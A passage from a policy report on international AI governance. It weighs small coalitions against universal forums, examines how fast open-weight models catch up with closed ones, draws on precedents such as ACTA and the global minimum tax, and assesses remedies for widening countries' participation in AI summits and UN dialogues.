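Small groups of allies agree quickly partly because they are small, but also because they begin with similar views. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what other governments will accept. If India or Brazil objects to a rule, leaving that country out of the first round only postpones the argument.

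Adan's main reply is that a faster discussion may also be less informed. Countries without leading AI companies still have policy and technical experts, and some play a distinctive part in the industry, such as collecting and labelling training data. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, give the example of mobile money in Kenya. The M-PESA service lifted about 2 per cent of Kenyan households out of poverty, but it also exposed people to new kinds of fraud, which Kenyan regulators had to respond to before most regulators elsewhere had seen them.

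The example concerns a consumer service, so it is only loosely related to frontier AI. A closer case would be safeguards that work in English but fail in Hausa or Bengali, a problem that testers in Nigeria or Bangladesh are more likely to notice. Even so, this is mainly a reason to consult people from more countries. Organisers could invite a Nigerian tester to examine a model without giving Nigeria's government a vote on when the developer may release it.

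### How concentrated is frontier AI?

A small group would also make sense if its members could remove most of the danger by themselves. As Adan describes the reasoning, the risks come mostly from the countries that host leading AI companies, so responsible policies in those countries may be enough for now.

The UN scientific panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of supercomputer capacity and China has 15 per cent, which supports the first half of this claim. UN News (2026) adds that companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site, reports the panel's count of notable models from 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. The two countries therefore produced 88 per cent of them.

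Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reach a similar result with a different measure. They report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Their measure counts chips by where they end up, whether or not they are in one of the largest machines.

On these figures, the small group would be the United States and China, but governments have usually chosen a different one. China was not in the leaders' session at Bletchley, and the nine countries that joined the United States there share the remaining 10 per cent of supercomputer capacity with the rest of the world. Trust and shared values may be good reasons for such a group to meet, but it does not cover all the places where the risk begins.

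Control over the technology doesn't settle who deserves a say, either. Adan argues that AI products affect people everywhere, through misuse, bias and lost jobs as well as better healthcare and education, so there is an ethical case for those people helping to design the rules. Podar and colleagues, youth advocates mostly from the Global South, appeal to the principle "nothing about us without us" and say the region has 88 per cent of the world's population.

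This ethical argument holds even if a small group would write excellent rules. But it does not establish how much influence each country should have, and a country can have a right to be heard without having a right to block an agreement. People in Kenya or Nepal also have an interest in getting effective safety rules soon. A hospital in Nairobi might be better off under a good rule that Kenya did not write than with no rule while 193 governments negotiate. The argument is therefore strongest against permanent exclusion and weaker against a first round among a few countries, provided that round is short.

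### How quickly do frontier abilities spread?

Adan expected AI abilities that only a few countries had in 2023 to reach many more as development became cheaper and technical knowledge spread. They spread fastest through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the models. Users of a closed model can only send requests to a system that the developer controls.

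Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trail closed ones. He took an open model's score on an index of AI ability and counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its score was 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

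The gap seems somewhat longer for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, and the top open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

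| What the estimate compares | Date | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability, average for the most capable open models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

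The third row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings. Epoch AI put the general gap at around three months in October 2025 and four months the following May, so its estimates do not show the gap closing steadily. Raschka's figures also vary. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. The gap also widens between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

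These estimates probably understate how far ahead the leading companies are, because they compare open models with products the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to what people can do with a model in practice.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind by September. Restricting access had given the defenders a lead of about five months.

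The remaining obstacle for many users is the expensive servers that the largest open models need. That obstacle also weakens with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

This does not mean that the ability to build frontier systems has spread. The leading open models come from Chinese and American companies, so the Chinese and American governments can still act before a developer publishes the weights. After publication, no government can recall them. A small group can therefore control the source of the risk for a few months at a time, but only if it includes China, because the United States and its allies have no authority over Chinese models such as Kimi and GLM.

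### What a lag of months means for joining later

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous skill in January, and a small group of governments starts work on a rule for it. If open models lag six months behind closed ones, anyone can download a model with the same skill by July. If the group needs a year to agree and other countries need another year to join, they accept the rule 18 months after the skill became freely available.

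By then a rule about who may use the original model is not much use. It matters more whether each country can protect its hospitals and power stations, investigate attacks and warn its neighbours. The small group cannot do these jobs for other governments. Adan makes a similar point about software for designing biological molecules. If one country fails to stop someone publishing a tool that helps make weapons, the failure could affect the whole world.

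Participation in past summits widened slowly by this standard. The much larger Paris summit came fifteen months after Bletchley, which is at least twice as long as open models take to catch up with a given closed model, based on the lags in the table.

However, a short lag is also a reason to act quickly, which small groups are supposed to be able to do. If a dangerous ability will spread in six months, governments can hardly wait for a universal negotiation. This objection is strong for urgent decisions about a particular model, but weaker for lasting rules, such as a requirement to test every new model for certain skills. Governments have more time to negotiate lasting rules widely, because a rule that comes too late for one generation of models can still be useful for the next.

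In the book that Chesterman reviews, Matthijs Maas suggests that small, informal groups of like-minded countries can settle norms that later become a basis for wider cooperation. Chesterman objects that this takes time, which everyone else might not have. An exclusive process can therefore be slow, as a universal one is, because other countries may take a long time to adopt the norms.

### Four attempts to start small

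Adan's last argument for small groups is that their rules can spread. She cites the Brussels effect of the EU's data protection law and a plan for a global minimum tax, which began in the OECD and the G20 before more than 130 countries joined. She contrasts these with two failures, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA). The UN's work on cyber security is also a useful comparison because it moved from small groups of experts to a forum open to all.

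| Attempt | Who started it | What happened next | Influence of latecomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI, 1995–1998 | OECD members, 29 by the end of 1996 | Talks collapsed | None, as there was no treaty to join |
| ACTA, 2008–2012 | 37 countries and the EU | 31 countries and the EU signed, but only Japan ratified | None, and applicants would have needed the members' approval |
| Global minimum tax, 2013–2021 | OECD and G20 members | 136 of 140 participating jurisdictions agreed in October 2021 | Some on secondary rules, little on the rate |
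| UN cyber security talks, from 2004 | Experts from 15 countries, later 20 and then 25 | A group open to all UN members began in 2019 | Added subjects and a permanent forum, but kept the earlier norms |

The OECD's members began negotiating the Multilateral Agreement on Investment in 1995. They wanted strong protection for foreign investors and planned to open the finished treaty to other countries. Campaigners published a leaked draft in 1997, and the members disagreed about culture, labour standards and the environment. France pulled out in October 1998, and the talks ended that December. Rich countries then pressed for investment rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where developing countries resisted until WTO members dropped the subject from the negotiations in 2004.

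The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was meant to strengthen action against counterfeit goods and copyright infringement. Negotiators finished it in 2010 after about two and a half years of mostly secret talks. China and India, which had not taken part, criticised the draft at the World Trade Organization that year. But the agreement failed mainly because the European Parliament rejected it in July 2012, by 478 votes to 39, after large protests. Only one of the six ratifications it needed to take effect was ever made.

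Insiders brought down both agreements, although Adan suggests that they faltered because exclusion made the sidelined countries mistrustful. That mistrust was real, but the two cases are better evidence that a small group can fail to agree, or can lose support at home by negotiating in secret. Nobody found out whether the excluded countries would have joined later, because neither group had a working agreement to offer them.

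The minimum tax did win support beyond the G7. The OECD and the G20 agreed a first package of measures against tax avoidance in 2015, and in 2016 they opened the project to other countries that accepted minimum standards from that package. The newcomers therefore had formally equal status when serious negotiations on the minimum tax began. In practice, the G7's finance ministers announced a rate of at least 15 per cent in June 2021, and 130 jurisdictions backed the same figure less than a month later, although an organisation of African tax authorities had wanted at least 20 per cent.

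Latecomers gained a secondary rule that lets developing countries tax certain payments that companies send abroad if the recipient pays less than 9 per cent. But Ireland, an OECD member, got the words "at least" removed from the main commitment before it would agree. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refused to sign in October 2021, and the rate did not change.

The United States, the most powerful founder, had much more success in changing the terms. After it rejected the deal in 2025, the G7 agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the deal's main rules, and the 147 jurisdictions then in the project accepted an arrangement along these lines in January 2026. Many developing countries had meanwhile turned to the UN. In November 2023, a General Assembly committee voted 125 to 48 for a resolution, led by African states, to begin work on a UN tax convention.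 Most OECD members voted against it.

The cyber talks began with a group of 15 government experts, who failed to agree on a report in 2005. Later groups succeeded, and in 2015 experts from 20 countries agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly called on all members to follow them. A group of 25 failed to agree on a report in 2017, and Russia then proposed a group open to every UN member. The General Assembly approved it in December 2018 by 119 votes to 46, with the United States voting against.

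The open group adopted a report by consensus in March 2021, less than two years after it began work, so a large forum was no slower than the small ones that had deadlocked. Its members endorsed the existing 11 norms, but proposals for new ones went into a separate, non-binding summary by the chair. The newcomers had more effect on the agenda, and the group gave more attention to helping poorer countries defend their networks. In 2025 a second open group agreed to establish a permanent forum.

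The two attempts that spread both began with groups that included rival powers. China, India and Russia belong to the G20, and all five permanent members of the Security Council had experts in the cyber groups. The two that failed, the MAI and ACTA, did not include China, India or Russia. Four cases on very different subjects cannot prove that this made the difference. But if it did, the leaders' group at Bletchley looks more like the two failures, and a core that included China and India would have better prospects.

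Both successes also took a long time. The tax project took eight years to reach agreement on a rate, and 15 years passed between the first group of cyber experts and the first open one. Such a wait may be tolerable for tax, but it is very long for a technology whose best products become downloadable in months.

The precedents fairly consistently show that latecomers can add provisions that help them and sometimes create new institutions, but rarely renegotiate the central bargain unless they are powerful enough to wreck it. This supports Adan's warning about lock-in. An early AI agreement might lock in an emphasis on preventing the spread of technology, which she expected poorer countries to see as a threat to their development.

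She also warned that excluded countries might join a rival coalition, and noted in 2023 that China had announced an AI study group within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The founding of WAICO in 2026 appears to support her warning, but its limited appeal in Africa suggests that excluded governments still consider what a rival offers.

### Who would decide how fast frontier AI develops?

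In autumn 2026 the debate turned to pacing, or slowing the development or release of the most capable models so that safeguards can keep up. Pacing is a hard case for small groups because the decision would depend on how a few companies act but affect nearly everyone. Some proposals would slow development only indirectly, for example by delaying a model's release until it has been tested.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Who would be bound |
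|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Governments, possibly through a new international institution | Developers in countries that adopt the rules |
| Paris declaration | The nine governments and nine companies that signed | The signatories, voluntarily |
| Demis Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded organisation in the United States | Developers that sell to the American market |
| Talks between Washington and Beijing | Two governments | Mainly their own developers |
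| UN framework proposed at Bridgetown | UN member states | Countries that agree to it |

Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He asked governments to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks and to finish it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

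Most delegations raised AI at the General Assembly in September, but few of the governments most willing to write rules have frontier developers. Neither the United States nor China signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch or the Paris declaration. The signatories can keep untested models out of their own markets, some of which are large, but they cannot stop American or Chinese companies from training them.

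AI companies can make commitments that the US government has not made. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration although the US government did not. Their signatures give the declaration some reach inside the United States, but each company chooses its own obligations and can abandon them. A voluntary slowdown would also give an advantage to any competitor that did not join.

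Open models make this problem worse. If the best closed models stopped improving for three months while other developers carried on, an open model as close behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro could catch up. That may overstate the danger, because open developers learn from closed models and might slow down too. Still, a pacing agreement without China would leave out the developers of the most capable open models. China would have its own reasons for suspicion. In a 2025 report, the World Internet Conference, a body based in Beijing, complains that some countries restrict exports in the name of "technology control" and argues that these restrictions have not stopped AI from spreading.

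An agreement that did cover open models would affect many more countries. In a brief published the day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's scientific panel advised governments that they need not build frontier systems and can instead adapt open models to local languages and needs at modest cost, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). If Washington and Beijing agreed to delay the release of open weights, a ministry in Ghana or Peru that had followed this advice would have to wait for its next model, even though the agreement would not legally bind its government.

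Mia Mottley said at Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also reported that participants wanted support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. A pacing rule could satisfy both aims if it applied only to systems far beyond what a newcomer could build. But algorithms improve and chips become cheaper, so a fixed limit on ability would eventually apply to developers in countries that had no part in setting it. Being able to revise the limit therefore gives a country as much power as setting it.

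Different parts of a slowdown may need different groups. An emergency needs a small group, for the same reason an incident channel does, but deciding how much risk is acceptable may need a wider one. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid, but their expertise doesn't settle whether a country that would gain little from the model should accept that chance. Chesterman's complaint that writers often ask what "we" should do about AI applies here, because the companies and governments with power over it have different interests from each other and from everyone else.

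Somebody must also decide when a slowdown ends. The companies will know most about whether their safeguards work, but they lose money while they wait. The two leading governments may want to resume as soon as either suspects the other of cheating. Other countries could worry that the slowdown will last too long and become the "gatekeeping" that Pakistan warned of. A small group could start a slowdown quickly, but it would struggle to convince outsiders that it had chosen the right moment to end it.

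Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline. If downloadable models continue to trail the best public ones by about as long as they do now, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best public ones well before that deadline.

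## Which changes would widen participation, and which cause does each address?

Most proposals for widening participation address only one cause of absence. A travel grant would not have brought Nepal to the Bletchley summit, because Britain had not invited it. Another invitation would not help Kenya, which already belongs to the network of safety institutes. Its envoy complains that testers like his colleagues lack access to the models.

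Two groups have published much of the detailed advice. The Center on International Cooperation (CIC), a research centre at New York University, has focused on the UN's Global Dialogue. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, has worked with a research centre in Delhi on both the Dialogue and the AI summits.

### Inertia: new lists, criteria, regions and hosts

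The simplest remedy for an inherited guest list is to write a new one. Organisers would start from all 193 UN members, decide what the meeting is for, and record why each country is or is not invited. This would take some weeks of staff time, and the meetings would lose some continuity because newcomers did not negotiate the earlier texts.

France's talks on frontier models in November 2026 suggest that a meeting can stay small without relying on the usual countries. About 50 people took part, in Paris or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). Bahrain and Sierra Leone, two of the nine governments that signed the resulting declaration, were among the 118 the UN advisory body had counted as absent. France has not explained how it chose its guests, so it may have relied on its own diplomatic contacts.

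Published criteria should also make it harder to choose participants out of habit, but they fail if they come from an older group. GPAI publishes its entry conditions, yet nearly all the countries that have joined since 2022 were OECD members.

The co-chairs of the UN's first Dialogue issued an open call for governments and others to apply to lead its thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. The people selected would open the sessions, help settle the programme and record the main points, which gave them some control over the agenda. The co-chairs wrote in the United Nations' *Thematic Co-Leads for the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that there were more good applicants than places. An open call costs little, and this one showed demand for such roles, though some of it came from outside government.

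Reserving seats by region would change the membership much more. The table compares the 28 countries at Bletchley with 28 seats divided in proportion to the size of each UN regional group.

| UN regional group | Countries at Bletchley | Proportional share of 28 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 8 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 9 | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 5 |
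| Western Europe and others | 13 | 4 |

Few hosts would accept strict proportionality, since it would leave four seats for a group that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France and Germany. A minimum of four seats per region would be easier to accept. Under that rule, Britain could have kept every guest and added six countries: one from Africa, two from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe.

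CIC supports a version of this idea. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) recommends regional balance and explicit targets for the mix of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The UN's scientific panel already aims for regional balance, but few of its African members clearly have African employers. Seats for governments would avoid that problem, because officials work for the country they represent.

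A new host can change who is invited and what is discussed, as India did in Delhi. But every host in the summit series so far attended Bletchley, and so did the next two, Switzerland in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028 (Swissinfo). Hickok and colleagues, writing for GNI and its partner in Delhi, criticise the lack of a multi-year agenda and of an open process for choosing hosts.

Co-hosting one summit seems to be one way to host a later one. India co-hosted the Paris summit before hosting its own, and the Emirates announced that they would co-host in Geneva, although Hickok and colleagues noted in April 2026 that this was unconfirmed. A host could therefore widen participation by choosing a partner that had never attended a frontier summit. A country could also share the work of hosting with an international organisation, as Barbados, one of the 118 absent countries, did when it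 held the Bridgetown summit with the UN.

Hickok and colleagues also count the lack of a central secretariat as a weakness of the summits. A secretariat would give governments earlier notice, which helps small delegations, but it would also keep a permanent contact list. If the secretariat had no duty to revise that list, it could make inertia worse.

### Chosen exclusion: entry routes, reporting and review

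Published criteria help less when organisers want to keep a country out, because the organisers can write criteria that the country fails. A formal process for joining the inner group would limit their discretion further. Members would publish the conditions for joining, answer each application by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal.

GPAI comes closest to this, but any member can block an applicant. The network of safety institutes has not published a way for new countries to join, although CSIS has urged it to admit more.

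The G7 may soon create another closed group. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that its digital ministers discussed frontier AI on 20 October 2026, and that a dedicated high-level group was among the options. Pierson's account of path dependence suggests that changes are easiest at the start, so if the ministers create this group, they could write the entry rules then.

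An entry route could help Brazil or Switzerland, since nobody has explained why they were missing from the leaders' session at Bletchley. It would probably not help China, because the members' objection is distrust, which meeting a technical standard would not remove. But the members would at least have to put their refusal in writing.

Closed groups could also report to universal ones. Camelli and de Mooij want the UN secretary-general to map existing bodies and set out models for coordinating them, including who would report to whom. They expect resistance from governments that have invested in the G7's Hiroshima process or the summits, and they would present the UN's role as complementing those forums.

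The signatories of the Paris declaration of November 2026 made a promise of this kind. In the text published by Government.nl, they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also recognised that the network of safety institutes could make test results more accessible "to countries across different regions". But they didn't set a date for the repository or say who would run it.

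Reporting to outsiders is easier than admitting new members, although someone must remove details that would help an attacker. But outsiders usually hear about a decision after members have made it. To influence the agenda, they would need to see drafts and receive answers to their comments.

The third remedy is to review the criteria at fixed dates. The memo by Velasco and colleagues calls for periodic reviews of its proposed core group but sets no timetable. A stricter rule would end each country's membership after, say, three years unless the group renewed it. Keeping the old list would then require a decision. Members might commit less to a group they could soon have to leave, so the term could not be too short.

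No closed AI forum seems to have tried this. The UN Dialogue comes closest to having an expiry date, since it has no sessions planned after 2027, but it is open to everyone.

### Lack of capacity: delegates, staff, testing and money

The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, according to Camelli and de Mooij, so developing countries depend on donors for travel. If one trip costs $5,000, sending two delegates from each of the 118 absent countries would cost only about $1.2 million per session. Hickok and colleagues warn, however, that funding travel and organising events is not enough for people who have no say over the agenda. They are mainly concerned with civil society, but paying for travel is also not enough for an official who arrives without a brief.

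Remote participation avoids both the fare and the visa. CIC recommends online consultations open to every mission, and formats that let technical experts join from home. The first co-chairs took up part of this approach, combining online and in-person meetings with written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), published by GNI, reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. This roughly matches the African and Asia-Pacific groups' 56 per cent share of UN membership. But civil society groups sent more submissions than any other kind of participant, and the figure does not show how many African or Asian governments made submissions.

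Small meetings can also let participants join online. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the November talks in Paris this way, and Japan signed the declaration. But her government has specialists who can study a draft beforehand, and governments without such specialists would still lack them if they joined online.

Neighbouring countries could share specialists instead. The Caribbean Community, for instance, might employ five engineers and lawyers to follow the AI forums and brief all its members. At $150,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $750,000 a year, far less than a team for every government.

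Among published proposals, Aneja and Gupta's is the closest to a shared negotiating staff. It calls for regional hubs that meet regularly and have the mandate and resources to shape the Dialogue's priorities. Camelli and de Mooij suggest regional workshops and centres for building capacity. Neither proposal includes a shared negotiating staff, and no AI forum appears to have tried one. Governments would still have to agree on what the staff should say, or accept that it only advises them.

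Joint testing of models addresses a more technical gap. Members of the network of safety institutes have run several joint exercises since 2024. One covered ten languages, including Swahili, and found that the strength of a model's safeguards varied between them. Kenya could contribute without a frontier developer of its own, but it owed its place to its membership of the network.

CIC's proposal would reach further. Camelli and de Mooij want the UN's scientific panel and national regulators to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with risk categories and rules on what developers must disclose. They acknowledge that this depends on companies, which control access to the models and the safety data. It would also require secure computers and trained testers. They do not estimate the cost.

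The proposed UN capacity fund is the most expensive remedy. The UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in 2024, and at the Delhi summit António Guterres asked for $3 billion. Camelli and de Mooij describe a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme that would support:

- regional AI infrastructure
- computing power for research and testing
- AI tools that work with slow internet connections or by text message
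- open datasets in many languages

More than 150 countries have no computing hub for AI, according to International Telecommunication Union figures cited by Camelli and de Mooij. At a GNI event after the first Dialogue, participants from civil society, industry and international organisations raised the lack of finance in the Global South, language barriers and the need for a more transparent agenda (Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)).

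The fund is still a proposal, so it has no results to assess. Its planned uses would mostly help countries build and use AI, and none includes paying for negotiators, so a government could gain a computing centre and still have nobody to send to New York. One per cent of the $3 billion would cover the travel costs estimated above for about 25 annual sessions.

### Matching the remedy to the country

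The same remedy can help one country and do nothing for another, as these cases show.

| Country and forum | Obstacle | Remedy that would miss it | Remedy that might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal, Bletchley summit | No invitation | Travel money | Reserved regional seats |
| Sweden, frontier summits | No invitation, for no stated reason | Capacity fund | A new list with reasons |
| China, network of safety institutes | Distrust among members | Technical entry criteria | Published results and direct talks |
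| Kenya, network of safety institutes | Little access to models | Another invitation | Joint testing with developers' cooperation |
| Uganda, UN meetings in New York | Visas | Travel money | Remote participation or another venue |
| United States, UN Dialogue | Its own choice | All of the above | A reason to take part |

Many countries face several obstacles at once. Nepal, for example, would need an invitation, the fare and someone who knows the subject, and providing only one of these would make little difference. The order also matters, because governments are unlikely to train frontier AI specialists for meetings they do not expect to attend. A firm invitation a year in advance may therefore do more for capacity than a course that leads to no meeting.

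### The meetings planned for 2027

Four sets of meetings will show how far organisers are willing to change. The Dialogue needs no list of invited countries, and as of early December 2026 no list appears to be public for the other three.

| Meeting | Date | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|
| Second UN Global Dialogue, New York | 3–4 May 2027 | All 193 UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society |
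| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Governments and other groups, with no published criteria for countries |
| G20 under the United Kingdom | During 2027 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, plus guests of the chair |
| AI summit in Japan | No date, but "early" | Not announced |

The second Dialogue has a harder task than the first. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

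Governments must also decide whether the Dialogue will meet a third time. Under the August 2025 resolution, quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), it will "initially" meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. That wording allows more sessions but does not schedule any. Small states have the most to lose if the Dialogue lapses, because it is the forum where they can discuss AI without needing an invitation.

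In CIC's plan for these months, Camelli and de Mooij propose an ambitious two-year process that ends with a negotiated Global AI Governance Roadmap and six annexes, on subjects from frontier testing to government use of AI. Yet they describe the Dialogue itself as non-negotiating, so governments would have to accept more than they agreed to in 2025. They also warn that many missions could not handle heavy negotiations in the first year. Six annexes could overwhelm the same missions in the second year, unless shared staff or regional workshops come first.

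Switzerland has published more about the theme of the 2027 Geneva AI summit than about who will attend. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, promises participants from governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society, and invites all these groups to preparatory events called the "Road to Geneva" (*Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Swiss officials told ThePrint that the summit would be an inclusive platform but did not say which governments would attend (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026).

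The Swiss government received early advice through an invitation-only roundtable in April 2026 and an open call for written submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. The resulting report, ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), recommends treating inclusion as a process, with preparation in several languages and events across regions. Hickok and colleagues fear that attendance from the Global South could fall after the Delhi summit, especially among researchers and civil society. Publishing the invitation criteria before the preparatory events would give absent governments time to ask for a place.

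Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). This would bring China, India, Brazil and the African Union into the discussion because they are already members. The African Union could speak for every African government, but only if they can agree on a position. The chair also has some power over who attends. The United States did not invite South Africa, a full member, when it began its presidency in December 2025, so Britain's choices will matter for members as well as guests.

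Japan's plans are the least certain. In November, Takaichi spoke of hosting an AI summit "at an early date" and linked it to Japan's policy of a free and open Indo-Pacific, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). Japan already has two convenient guest lists, neither of which includes China. The Hiroshima Friends Group would give it about 65 countries, and the leaders' session at Bletchley ten.
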